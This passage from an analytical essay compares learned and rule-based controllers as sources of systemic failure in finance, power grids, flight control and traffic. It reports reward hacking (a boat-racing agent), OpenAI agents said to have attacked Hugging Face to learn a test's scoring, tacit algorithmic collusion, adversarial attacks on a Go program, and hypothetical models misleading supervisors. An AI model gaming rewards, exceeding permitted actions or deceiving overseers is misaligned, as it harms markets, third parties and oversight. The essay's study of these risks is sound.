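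Common information reduces disagreement between institutions. Many buy data from the same few vendors, such as Bloomberg and S&P Global, and may settle on similar AI methods because those methods work. Their signals then tend to be wrong at the same time, and fewer institutions buy when others sell. If the shared signal is precise enough, the reasoning behind the single threshold also no longer holds, because each institution knows what the others have seen. For a system of middling strength, the expectation that everyone will stay and the expectation that everyone will run can then both be self-fulfilling. Danielsson and Uthemann assume this similarity between AI systems and do not measure it.

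Speed is the only one of the three that moves the threshold by a simple formula. Let μ be the share of institutions that use AI. They always get their money out if they run. Human-run institutions are slower and succeed only with probability *p*. The threshold becomes

θ\* = (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − μ)*p* + μ].

The bracket is the share of institutions that would get out if everyone tried. With *c*/*b* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.7, the formula gives:

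| AI share (μ) | Share that gets out if all run | Crisis threshold (θ\*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Slow institutions unintentionally protect the system, because a withdrawal that comes too late does not drain it. This protection disappears as institutions adopt AI. A system with a strength of 0.35 survives when half the institutions use AI and fails when all of them do. If every strength from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the chance of a crisis would rise from 28% to 40%.

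The size of the effect depends on how slow people are to begin with. If human runs already succeeded 95% of the time, the threshold would rise only from 0.38 to 0.40. However fast runs become, the threshold can never exceed *c*/*b*, its value when everyone who runs gets out.

### Speed without learning

Nothing in the formula represents learning. μ is the share of institutions that always get out in time, and an institution using a fixed rule to sell on a low signal would count towards it just as one using a neural network would. A market that replaced slow people with fast rule-based traders would move from 0.28 to 0.40 in the same way. For this mechanism, Danielsson and Uthemann's mathematics supports the first view more strongly than their prose does.

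Faster human reactions have the same effect. If *p* rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and nobody uses AI, the threshold rises to 0.36, which is higher than when AI runs half the institutions and *p* stays at 0.7. Something like this has already happened. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, observe that digital banking and online communication have made bank runs faster than when depositors queued at a branch. During the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day, according to Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*. Some of the speed that people fear from AI may therefore already be here, which would leave less for AI to add.

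The same remedy could work whether fast institutions use written rules or learned ones. Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks commit in advance to lending that starts automatically in a crisis, because officials may decide too slowly. In the game, this stronger version of a familiar defence would reduce the loss from staying. With *b* = 10, *c* = 4 and every institution using AI, covering about 42% of that loss would bring the threshold back from 0.40 to 0.28, offsetting the whole effect of speed. The calculation ignores what the support would cost and the risks it might encourage banks to take.

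In the 2025 revision, though, Danielsson and Uthemann also call AI "qualitatively different" from high-frequency trading. They argue that learning systems can adapt to one another, coordinate without being instructed to, and anticipate the trading halts that exchanges impose. A halt ended the flash crash of 2010, so a system that learned to get around halts would defeat a safeguard that had worked, which would be a new kind of failure. But the game contains no halts and its players do not learn, so the claim, which may be right, needs support from elsewhere.

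### When the players have learned the wrong payoffs

The players in the game are rational and know the exact payoffs from running and staying. A trained controller has only estimates, which can be wrong. The game therefore cannot produce a run that starts because the players have learned the wrong thing, and the absence of such runs from the game is not evidence that they don't happen. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that a typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in only about one year in 43, so an AI system has few examples to learn from and is least reliable when it matters most, but they leave this problem out of the game.

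Anand and colleagues found one such error when they had learning algorithms play the investors in a comparable game. Thirty investors choose between taking 1 now and staying in a fund, where the return depends on the fund's strength and on how many others leave. In one version, those two things fully determine the return. In the other, they determine only the average return, which is the same as in the first version, but the fund sometimes defaults and pays nothing. A rational investor who cares only about the average would behave identically in both. But investors trained by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of what each action pays, withdrew too often when defaults were possible, even from strong funds.

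This happens because, after each round, the new estimate is nine-tenths of the old one plus a tenth of the latest payoff. In a fund that pays 2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, as long as the others stay, staying is worth 1.2 on average and leaving is worth 1. A learner that has correctly estimated 1.2 and then meets two defaults in a row will lower its estimate to 1.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.97. Leaving now looks better, so the learner leaves, and it then sees what staying pays only in occasional random experiments, which become rarer as training goes on. A short run of bad luck can therefore become a lasting habit of leaving. Each learner that leaves also reduces the return for those that stay, so the error spreads.

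Investors run by a large language model, DeepSeek's R1, did not make this mistake. They failed to coordinate when the fund's strength was common knowledge and fell in the range where everyone might stay or everyone might leave. Copies of the model with the same instructions made different choices, and only some withdrew. When each copy received its own slightly noisy signal, their choices clustered around the threshold that theory predicts. The assumption of rational players therefore fits this language model fairly well in that setting, but fits Q-learning poorly when defaults are possible.

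A fixed rule would not develop the Q-learning error in the same way, because a written instruction to withdraw below some level of strength does not change after two unlucky rounds. The error is less new when compared with human behaviour, however. Anand and colleagues call it the "hot stove effect", a term that other researchers coined in 2001 for overreaction to bad experiences. The result is also an ordinary run on a fund. Whether this counts as a new kind of failure depends on whether the usual protections, such as limits on withdrawals, still work when investors have learned to leave too early.

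Fu and colleagues provide some evidence on protections. They simulated a bank with fifteen depositors, all controlled by the same language model, who decide over twelve rounds whether to withdraw. In five trials with each of seven models, the bank failed 77% of the time, although it would have survived if the depositors had stayed. In a similar game about lenders renewing a company's debt, 83% of trials ended in default. Fu and colleagues chose the settings so that both success and failure were possible, so these rates are not forecasts. The rates also do not show that language models pull out more readily than people or fixed rules would.

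When depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, the bank failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. Banks have long formed similar coalitions through their clearing houses, so an old kind of defence prevented most of the failures among learned agents, as the first view would predict.

### The exchange at the Bank of England

People who work with these systems disagree about this too. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the UK, run an AI Consortium of members from banks, technology companies and universities. One of its working groups studies whether AI could help financial trouble spread. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for 9 February record that some members urged the group to consider whether its AI market scenarios posed new risks compared with algorithmic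 trading in general. The reply was that AI brings "non-determinism and scale effects" that traditional, deterministic systems do not have. The minutes record the members' views, not the Bank's, and give no evidence for either side.

The reply's point about scale is weaker than its point about non-determinism, because a larger version of a known failure differs only in rate. Non-determinism means that the same input can lead to different actions, but Min and Borch found that deterministic programs already produced unpredictable markets when they interacted. Non-determinism probably matters more for testing. A deterministic program that handles a situation correctly once will do so again if its inputs and internal state are the same, whereas an LLM agent that succeeds once may fail the next time.

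Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank and co-chair of the Consortium, has also distinguished AI agents from older trading programs. The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) reports her concern that agents with much less human supervision could all respond to one signal in the same way at the same time. Less supervision would be a real difference, but the mechanism is familiar, because many trading firms' programs stopped buying at the same time in 2010.

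By the Consortium's next meeting, the working group had described a failure that fits the first view less easily. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June distinguish problems that spread within minutes of a supplier's outage from errors that many firms share and that build up gradually. The gradual errors might become visible only when someone compares firms. Faster central bank lending or a trading halt would do little against them, because no single firm would see anything wrong until the errors had already spread.

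## The view that learning adds failures that fixed rules cannot have

People who hold the second view focus on failures that come from learning, which Danielsson and Uthemann's game leaves out. They accept that learned controllers may make existing kinds of accidents faster or larger, but argue that training also creates kinds of failure that written rules don't have.

### A break with earlier methods

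Gensler and Bailey's *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020) is an early statement of this view in finance. They call deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, a "fundamental discontinuity from prior analytical techniques". If it spreads widely, they expect financial firms to become more alike and more closely connected, and they think older regulations will probably fall short.

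Vereckey, in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*, summarises the routes by which Gensler and Bailey think a crisis could develop. In most of them, firms make the same mistake because they share data, model designs or advice software. Their precedent for this is the financial sector's reliance on three credit rating agencies before 2008, which did not involve neural networks. It is harder to find an old example of one other route, in which models at different firms might coordinate and regulators might recognise it only afterwards.

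Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, develop that idea for AI agents in general. They argue that groups of interacting agents can fail through miscoordination, conflict or collusion, and that these risks are distinct from those of single agents or less advanced technologies. Their reasoning is partly mathematical. When controllers adapt, their strategies change over time, and each strategy depends on what the other controllers have done. Without adaptation, only the controllers' actions and the state of the world change. But they also concede that the factors behind these risks "are not specific to AI systems". Their best-known example of a damaging feedback loop is the flash crash of 2010, in which the program that began the selling followed a written rule.

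A committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, published a more systematic attempt in December 2025. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, start from five familiar sources of financial crises:

- liquidity mismatches, as when a bank's depositors can withdraw at once but the bank cannot quickly sell its loans
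- common exposure to the same risk
- interconnected institutions
- services that have few suppliers
- heavy borrowing

They plot these five sources on a grid against eleven features AI already has and two it might acquire, and shade a square wherever a feature affects a source. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems affects all five sources. Concentration among suppliers and uniformity among models each affect four, while the complexity of the models affects only one.

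A shaded square means that the feature "either amplifies or creates" the risk, so the table does not distinguish more frequent failures from new kinds of failure. It could hardly do so, because its columns cover only five sources of crises, all older than modern AI, and a new source would have no column. Cecchetti and colleagues also warn that the number of shaded squares does not measure danger.

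In a shorter policy note, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues write that recalibrating existing policy tools is probably enough, but that concentrated suppliers, uniform models and more cyberattacks may require changes beyond the present framework. Those exceptions matter, but none of them requires learning. A dominant supplier of ordinary software creates the same dependence, as the AWS outage showed. Supporting the second view requires a mechanism in which the learning itself causes the damage.

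### Learning loops that become unstable

The oldest candidate for such a failure is the crash of an X-15 rocket plane. In the 1950s engineers began to build adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings from measurements while they operate. One of NASA's three X-15s had such a controller, the MH-96. On 15 November 1967 that plane broke up in a dive, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

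The MH-96 adjusted its gain, which is the strength of a controller's response to a given error. The gain must be high in thin air, where control surfaces have little effect, but the same gain can make the plane oscillate in dense air. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reconstruct how the MH-96 set the gain. It filtered its own output to isolate oscillations at around half a cycle per second, where instability usually appeared, and compared their size with a fixed threshold. It lowered the gain if they were larger and raised it if they were smaller, which kept the gain about as high as stability allowed. Pilots generally rated the X-15 with the MH-96 as highly as the two without it, or higher, and the difference was clearest during re-entry.

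Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence of the last flight. A minute after launch, an experiment on the wing caused electrical arcing that disturbed the plane's systems. Nobody had tested the experiment for high-altitude conditions. The plane slowly turned away from its direction of flight, and at 10:34:01 Adams reported that he was in a spin. The plane came out of the spin 29 seconds later, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. At 10:34:37 the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel as fast as they could move. The plane started to break up 17 seconds later under the loads from this oscillation.

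The adaptive system was therefore the immediate cause of the break-up, but a chain of other failures preceded it. Adams had reported warning lights, and ground control kept telling him that the flight looked good. Barshi and colleagues think Adams would very likely have survived if ground control had aborted the mission. He also forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the limit cycle. Engineers already knew that the system tended to oscillate near maximum gain.

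X-15s without adaptive control had a similar problem. *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System* (Tremant, 1962) covers the first 45 X-15 flights. It describes a limit cycle, mainly in roll, when the plane flew fast through dense air with the gain of its stability system set high. The pilot set the gain on those planes, whereas the MH-96 set it automatically. The X-15 is therefore weak evidence for a failure that only learning can produce. Dydek and colleagues believe that a modern adaptive controller would have prevented the crash, and theirs recovered in simulation after one control surface lost 80% of its effect. But that was a single assumed fault, so it doesn't justify their claim that every X-15 flight would now be safe.

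By about 1980, researchers had proved that some adaptive algorithms were stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew the form of the equations governing the machine. Real machines also have small, fast effects that the model leaves out. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) used a mathematical example in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* to show that such effects could make these algorithms unstable.

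In their example, the designer's model is a machine that takes about a second to respond, and the ideal feedback gain is 1. According to the model, no gain is too high. The real machine has an additional fast lag, and with it included, the machine's motion depends on the solutions of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458*k* = 0,

where *k* is the feedback gain. Disturbances die out only if 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458*k*, which means that *k* must stay below about 17. Since the ideal value is 1, this looks like a generous margin.

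The learning rule can use it all up. It changes *k* in proportion to the measured output multiplied by the error. Suppose the target is a constant 2, and a small ripple in the measurement produces an error *e* that swings evenly above and below zero. The measured output is then 2 + *e*, and *k* changes in proportion to

(2 + *e*) × *e* = 2*e* + *e*².

Over time the 2*e* averages to zero, but *e*² is never negative, so *k* keeps rising. If the ripple has an amplitude of 0.5 and the learning rate is 1, *k* rises by an average of 0.125 a second and passes 17 in a little over two minutes. The machine becomes unstable although neither it nor its surroundings have changed. In the full example a second gain also adapts, but the mechanism is the same.

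A controller with *k* fixed at 1 would run under the same ripple indefinitely, while one with *k* fixed at 20 would fail immediately, most likely during testing. The nearest equivalent in a written controller is the running sum of past errors in a PID controller. If a valve is already fully open and the room is still cold, the sum keeps growing, and the heating then stays on long after the room has warmed up. Engineers prevent this by capping the sum.

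A similar remedy works for adaptive gains. A designer can cap them, or stop the learning when the error is too small to be informative. According to a timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021), researchers developed such modifications after the discovery, and designs with guaranteed margins and wide use in industry followed. Learning therefore adds a source of failure, since a fixed gain cannot drift, but designers can contain the drift with a kind of safeguard they already used.

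But each new family of learning methods may need that defence again. Altın and Barton found the same weakness in controllers that improve by repeating a task, where researchers had paid the problem little attention. In the Indiana house, a learned parameter drifted to a value that implied sunlight cooled the building, which suggests that the parameter had no effective bound either.

### Learners that adapt to one another

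In Rohrs's example the ripple comes from outside, but when several learning controllers share a market or a network, each one's adjustments also disturb the others. Hammond and colleagues note that Q-learning finds the best policy under modest conditions when it learns alone, but can cycle when several learners have partly conflicting interests. This can undermine rules that work well for other participants. In a second-price auction, for example, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. Automated bidders that learn from one another may never settle on that strategy.

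Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two-Person Game*, found something more extreme in rock-paper-scissors. Each of their two players has a probability of choosing each move and adjusts it continuously by the rule

rate of change of a move's probability = probability × (the move's payoff − average payoff).

A move becomes more common when it does better than average against the opponent's current mixture of moves, and the opponent then adjusts. If a tie gives neither player any points, the two mixtures circle around the equilibrium, in which each move has a probability of one third, without reaching it. If a tie gives one player a small gain at the other's expense, some starting points lead to chaos. Almost identical starting points then produce completely different play, because the gap between them grows exponentially. Measuring the starting point a thousand times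 more precisely extends a forecast only by the time it takes the error to double about ten times.

This matters for control because a system can be unpredictable even when everyone knows every learning rule in it. Hammond and colleagues cite later work in which chaos becomes typical as the number of learners grows. They add that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody has seen such dynamics in today's most advanced AI systems. Nearly all the evidence comes from small games with simple algorithms. It is still unknown whether chaos persists in real learning, which is noisier than these equations.

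Fixed rules can also produce results that grow out of control when they respond to one another. The biologist Michael Eisen (2011) described two Amazon booksellers whose programs priced the same textbook about flies. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its own at 1.270589 times the first's. Either rule would have been harmless opposite a human seller, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 each round, and it eventually reached $23,698,655.93.

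The booksellers' rules stayed the same, so anyone who had both could have calculated the result in advance. When controllers learn, a test of how they behave together goes out of date as their strategies change. Freezing the controllers removes this difference, so chaotic learning is a risk only for systems whose controllers keep learning or retrain often. Hammond and colleagues suggest two ordinary engineering precautions, which are to limit the size and frequency of learning updates and to return to earlier strategies when behaviour passes a threshold.

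Learners can also settle into stable behaviour that nobody wanted. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each program's only objective was its own firm's profit, and the programs could not communicate. They measured the outcome as

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

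If competition would yield a profit of 100 and monopoly 200, a gain of 80% means a profit of 180. Two competing programs typically reached gains of 70 to 90%, depending on how they learned. The high prices were not simply a failure to find lower ones, because the programs had learned to punish price cuts without being programmed to do so. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, which made the first cut unprofitable, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

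Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, so it might not happen in a real market, but language models may not need as long. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on such models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. Some evidence also comes from real prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations. In places with two stations, profit margins rose if both seemed to have adopted pricing software, but not if only one had. The increase took about a year to appear, which would fit programs learning to avoid competition. But the researchers had to infer who used the software from sudden changes in how stations set prices, and they could not inspect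 the algorithms.

Financial trading may be open to the same behaviour. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated traders who have private information about an asset and learn by reinforcement. Heavy trading moves the price and reduces everyone's profit, so the traders jointly gain by holding back. In calm markets they learned to hold back by punishing one another, much as Calvano's programs did, when the price moved as if someone had traded too heavily. In noisy markets heavy trades sometimes did badly by chance, and the traders all overreacted and came to trade timidly. This resembles the hot stove effect that Anand and colleagues found among investors leaving a fund, except that here the learners profited from it.

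A programmer could write the same strategy as a rule, such as "match any price cut for five rounds, then return to the old price". People in markets with few sellers have also long kept prices high without discussing it. With learning, however, nobody has to intend the result. Competition authorities usually need evidence of an agreement or at least some contact between firms, and a written rule for punishing price cuts would be useful evidence. Learned collusion may involve no contact and no written rule, so it can get past a safeguard that catches many cartels, although that safeguard was already weak against tacit understandings between people. It causes customers a continuing loss rather than setting off a cascade, so it would matter for systemic failure mainly if it left markets with less trading to absorb a shock.

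### Excellent average play with large gaps

KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go largely by playing against itself, plays far better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it loses to human amateurs.

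In the most effective attack, the attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses the whole ring. A strong human player can learn the method and use it without a computer's help. It also works against other Go programs, so the weakness is not specific to one network.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a gap like this. If it decides one game in 100,000 between normal opponents, it barely affects the program's record, and a tester would need about 300,000 random games for a 95% chance of seeing the failure once. But an opponent who knows about the gap can reach it in nearly every game. A high average score is therefore weak evidence of how the program will perform in situations that are rare in testing but that someone, or a change in conditions, can make common.

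Rule-based systems have hidden gaps too. AWS's address automation had worked until two programs ran in an unlucky order. Rule-based and learned systems differ most clearly when people try to close the gap. AWS's engineers could identify the missing check in the code. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tried three defences against the ring attack. They tested a version of KataGo trained on hand-made examples of the attack, trained another through repeated rounds against new attackers, and built a third program on a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat every defended program in roughly 80 to 90% of games, and most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

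This is strong evidence that more training does not necessarily remove a known weakness, even in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner. The evidence applies only partly to infrastructure. Trading firms do look for weaknesses in one another's programs, but a heating controller has no such opponent. A weakness can still cause failure without an attacker, as it did for the racing drones that lost after a small change to the course. In a network, other learning systems can cause such changes. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a negotiating agent that has trained against too narrow a range of opponents and becomes dangerously overconfident when the stakes are high.

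A second difference is that a heating system or a power plant can have a fixed limit enforced from outside its controller. KataGo had no such limit, and it is hard to see what one would look like in Go. The results show how difficult it is to repair the controller itself, but not whether a simple outside limit would contain the damage.

### Goals reached by routes nobody wrote down

A written rule specifies an action, while a reward specifies a result and leaves the training process to find actions that produce it. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a controller trained to play a boat-racing video game. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The controller learned to circle in a lagoon where targets kept reappearing. The boat crashed into other boats, caught fire and never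 finished, but on average the controller scored about 20% more than human players.

Unlike the boat, which could only steer around a game, OpenAI agents attacked an outside company during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, according to an August 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

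We can describe the difference between these cases by the actions available to each system, without referring to motives. The designer of a learned controller chooses a reward and a set of permitted actions, and training searches for permitted behaviour that earns a high reward. The Madrid heating controller could set only a water temperature and some valve positions. A badly chosen reward might have left the house cold, but it could not have led the controller to do anything outside the heating system. An LLM agent that can run programs and use a network has a far larger set of actions, which nobody could list in advance. The risk that a system will earn its reward in an unforeseen way therefore grows with the range of actions at least as much as with the learning.

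Financial regulators worry about similar behaviour in markets. Financial Institutions News' *BoE looks at AI and financial stability* reports a speech by Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, who warned that the incentives of trading agents based on deep learning could diverge from the public good. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest this could happen if a model spread false news to move prices, or satisfied a regulatory requirement by misrepresenting a bank's balance sheet to its supervisors. Both examples are hypothetical, as is Danielsson and Uthemann's suggestion that learning systems could anticipate trading halts, although the Hugging Face attack makes that suggestion harder to dismiss.

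The nearest rule-based counterpart is the program that sold 75,000 futures contracts in 2010. It also followed a poorly chosen target, 9% of trading volume, at great cost to others. But it could only sell. It could not trade during the exchange's brief halt, and it resumed selling afterwards. No version of that program could have searched for another exchange or for a way to prevent the halt.

### Badly written rules also surprise their authors

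Critics of the second view reply that these failures are less new than they seem. Institutional Investor's column *SEC’s AI-Driven Market Risk Worries* argues, against Gensler and Bailey, that traditional quantitative investing already has the risks they attribute to deep learning. The mutual fund company in 2010, for example, did not expect its program to help crash the market. The same reply applies outside finance, since AWS's designers did not expect a clean-up routine to delete every address of their database. Much ordinary software surprises the people who build it, so surprise alone does not set learned controllers apart.

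This answers the X-15 accident well, because people wrote the procedure that adjusted the gain, it behaved as designed, and they already knew its main fault. It answers the drift in Rohrs's example nearly as well, because that mistake is also in a short written formula that engineers could analyse and correct. Chaotic learning requires strategies that change, which the booksellers' programs did not have, but the practical lesson of both is to test automatic systems together before connecting them.

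The reply is weaker against learned collusion, because nobody writes the collusive strategy the way someone writes a bad rule. In Calvano's market, people wrote an objective that any firm would consider legitimate, and the punishment strategy emerged from training. An investigator who read the code before training would have found nothing to object to. The Go results are also hard to attribute to bad specification. KataGo's objective, winning the game, was exactly right, but training still left a weakness that several later attempts did not fix.

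When a learned system earns its reward by a route its designer did not foresee, the failure is only partly new. The original error, such as rewarding targets instead of completion, is often one that any manager might make when setting a bonus. But someone who writes a bad rule can find out what it will do by working through the actions it contains. A designer who specifies a reward and a large set of possible actions has no such list to check, and those actions may include interfering with the safeguard itself. A rule that disconnects a generator at the wrong voltage is dangerous, but it does not lead the generator to alter the voltage meter.

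## The view that learned control can make systems more stable

Written rules caused much of the damage in the flash crash and the Iberian blackout. Each of these rules responded to one measurement and did not account for how its response affected the rest of the system. According to the third view, a controller trained on the behaviour of a whole system can avoid this problem and damp disturbances that fixed rules amplify.

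The view combines a claim about goals with a claim about learning. A controller designed to stabilize the whole system may well do better than one that manages a single part, but an engineer can also write a rule with that goal. The improvement is due to learning only if the learned controller finds a response that a written rule with the same goal would not produce. The most useful evidence therefore comes from tasks on which people have tried both kinds of control.

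### Cars that amplify a touch of the brakes

When a driver brakes briefly, the cars behind have to slow down. A line of cars is string stable if the disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car, and string unstable if it grows. Suppose the front car slows by 6 mph and each follower slows by 1.2 times as much as the car ahead. The seventh follower then slows by 6 × 1.2⁷, or about 21 mph, and if the line was travelling at 50 mph, the twelfth stops. With a factor of 0.9, the seventh follower slows by less than 3 mph. The factor is similar to λ in a power grid, except that it multiplies the size of one disturbance instead of the number of failures. Growing disturbances produce phantom jams, which have no visible cause.

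Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed on an open road and a set gap behind another car. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested it on seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. They could not see the manufacturers' code, so they fitted a formula to the cars' recorded behaviour:

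acceleration = *k*₁ × (gap − desired gap) + *k*₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed).

The desired gap is a fixed distance plus the distance the car covers in *T* seconds, and the full formula includes a short sensor delay. By this test, all seven models were string unstable at both their closest and widest following settings.

Gunter and colleagues then checked the result with real cars. A lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph, and seven identical cars followed with their cruise control at its closest setting. Each follower braked harder than the one ahead. The last dropped below 25 mph, where its cruise control switched off and the driver took over. The initial 6 mph drop had grown to 25 mph, a factor of about 1.23 per car. The fitted formula had predicted a drop of only 21 mph.

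The formula also shows what a better rule would need. If one ignores the sensor delay, every small disturbance shrinks along the line when

*k*₂*T* + *k*₁*T*²/2 > 1.

For the model in the eight-car test, at its closest setting, *k*₁ is 0.052, *k*₂ is 0.338 and *T* is 0.82 seconds, so the left side is only about 0.29. Across all seven models and both settings, it ranges from about 0.15 to 0.45. An engineer could raise it by making the car leave a longer gap or react more strongly to differences in speed, though sensor delay limits how strong the reaction can safely be. Gunter and colleagues cite rule-based designs that are string stable, including some in which the cars communicate. Written rules therefore don't have to amplify disturbances, although the tests show that manufacturers chose rules that do. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated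 Vehicles* that commercial systems concentrate on safety and comfort, which probably explains the choice.

Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* that a string-unstable system on a 2015 electric car could still damp some disturbances in lines of moderate length. The seven later models might also do better than human drivers, who cause phantom jams themselves, but Gunter and colleagues left that comparison for future work.

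A hand-designed algorithm was also the first to remove such waves on a real track. In Arizona in 2016, researchers had people drive around a ring, where stop-and-go waves formed, and a single car running the algorithm smoothed them out. Lee and colleagues report that a team at Berkeley later used reinforcement learning to train a controller that reproduced the ring result in simulation, and then extended the method to motorway and city traffic.

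### A hundred cars near Nashville

The two research groups joined others in a consortium called CIRCLES, which tested the idea on a public motorway. The trial ran on Interstate 24 from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls the trial the largest field test of automated vehicles aimed at smoothing traffic.

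Lee and colleagues used a layered system in which a central program, the Speed Planner, sent each of the 100 cars a target speed. The program used conventional estimation and control methods. It combined reports the cars sent every second with commercial traffic data that was about three minutes old. A car at 60 mph covers three miles in that time, so the program had to estimate what had changed since.

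On 97 of the cars, a controller trained by reinforcement learning took this target as an input, along with the car's own speed, whether the car had detected another vehicle ahead, and the current speed and gap settings of the cruise control. The controller chose new cruise control settings, which an onboard computer entered by electronically pressing the buttons on the steering wheel. It did not operate the brakes or the accelerator directly. The learned controller therefore worked through commercial cruise control, the same kind of system that Gunter and colleagues had found to be unstable.

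In training, the controller earned 1 point at each step, minus penalties for strong acceleration or braking, for straying from the target speed, for fuel consumption, and for leaving too short or too long a gap. The fuel penalty was based on the average consumption of several vehicles, so the controller could score higher by helping other vehicles save fuel.

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how the project trained a related controller. A simulated car replayed a real journey on Interstate 24. The learned controller drove the car behind it, and typically 24 simulated human drivers followed. The researchers trained the controller on 50-second pieces of only four recorded journeys, chosen because they contained waves. They report that it also worked on journeys it had not trained on. But the simulator had a single lane,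 so no car could cut in.

Designers can prepare a controller for some of the differences between a simulator and a road. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* describes an experiment with scaled-down vehicles at a roundabout. A controller trained with random noise in its measurements and actions cut travel time by 5% compared with one trained without noise. In later work, training against an adversary that chose the disturbances did better. Both methods prepare the controller only for the kinds of disturbance that designers include in training.

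On the Nashville cars, written rules limited the speed settings the learned controller could request. Each setting had to be between 20 and 73 mph, and no more than 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second. The manufacturer's cruise control kept its own safety functions and handled cars that cut in.

The trial had unusually good measuring equipment. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes almost 300 cameras on poles along the road, and Lee and colleagues write that the system recorded the path of every vehicle over four miles. The project aimed to cut fuel consumption considerably across all traffic by controlling a small share of the vehicles. The abstract of its final report to the US Department of Energy, *CIRCLES*, restates that aim and gives the controlled cars' share of local traffic as more than 2%, but reports no measured fuel saving.

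Whether such a small share is enough depends on how fast waves grow between controlled cars. If 2% of the cars in a single lane are controlled, there are 49 human-driven cars for each controlled one. If each human-driven car enlarges a disturbance by 2%, the 49 together multiply it by about 2.6, and a controlled car can cancel that growth by passing on only 38% of the disturbance that reaches it. At 10% per car, the disturbance grows more than 100-fold, which no single car could plausibly cancel. This simple calculation applies only to small disturbances, because real waves stop growing once traffic has halted.

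Any saving measured in the trial would be hard to attribute to learning. Traffic varies from day to day with demand, weather and accidents, and the trial lasted only five days. The team also designed the system so that they could choose each day's controller using data from the day before, so the five days may not all have tested the same controller. The Speed Planner, the learned controller and the manufacturer's cruise control all affected each car's speed. To isolate the effect of learning, researchers would need to alternate the trained controller with a hand-written one under the same planner, over many comparable days. The trial does show that a learned controller can work on ordinary cars in real traffic, within limits that people wrote.

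### Rerouting power before lines disconnect

Learning has a clearer potential advantage in running a power grid, because the number of possible actions is so large. When a line is close to its limit, an operator can change the connections inside substations so that some of the current takes another route. If the operator does this in time, the line stays in service, which lowers λ. But nobody can write down the best choice for every condition, because even if each substation has only two possible arrangements, a network with 14 substations has 16,384 combinations, and one with 118 has about 3 × 10³⁵.

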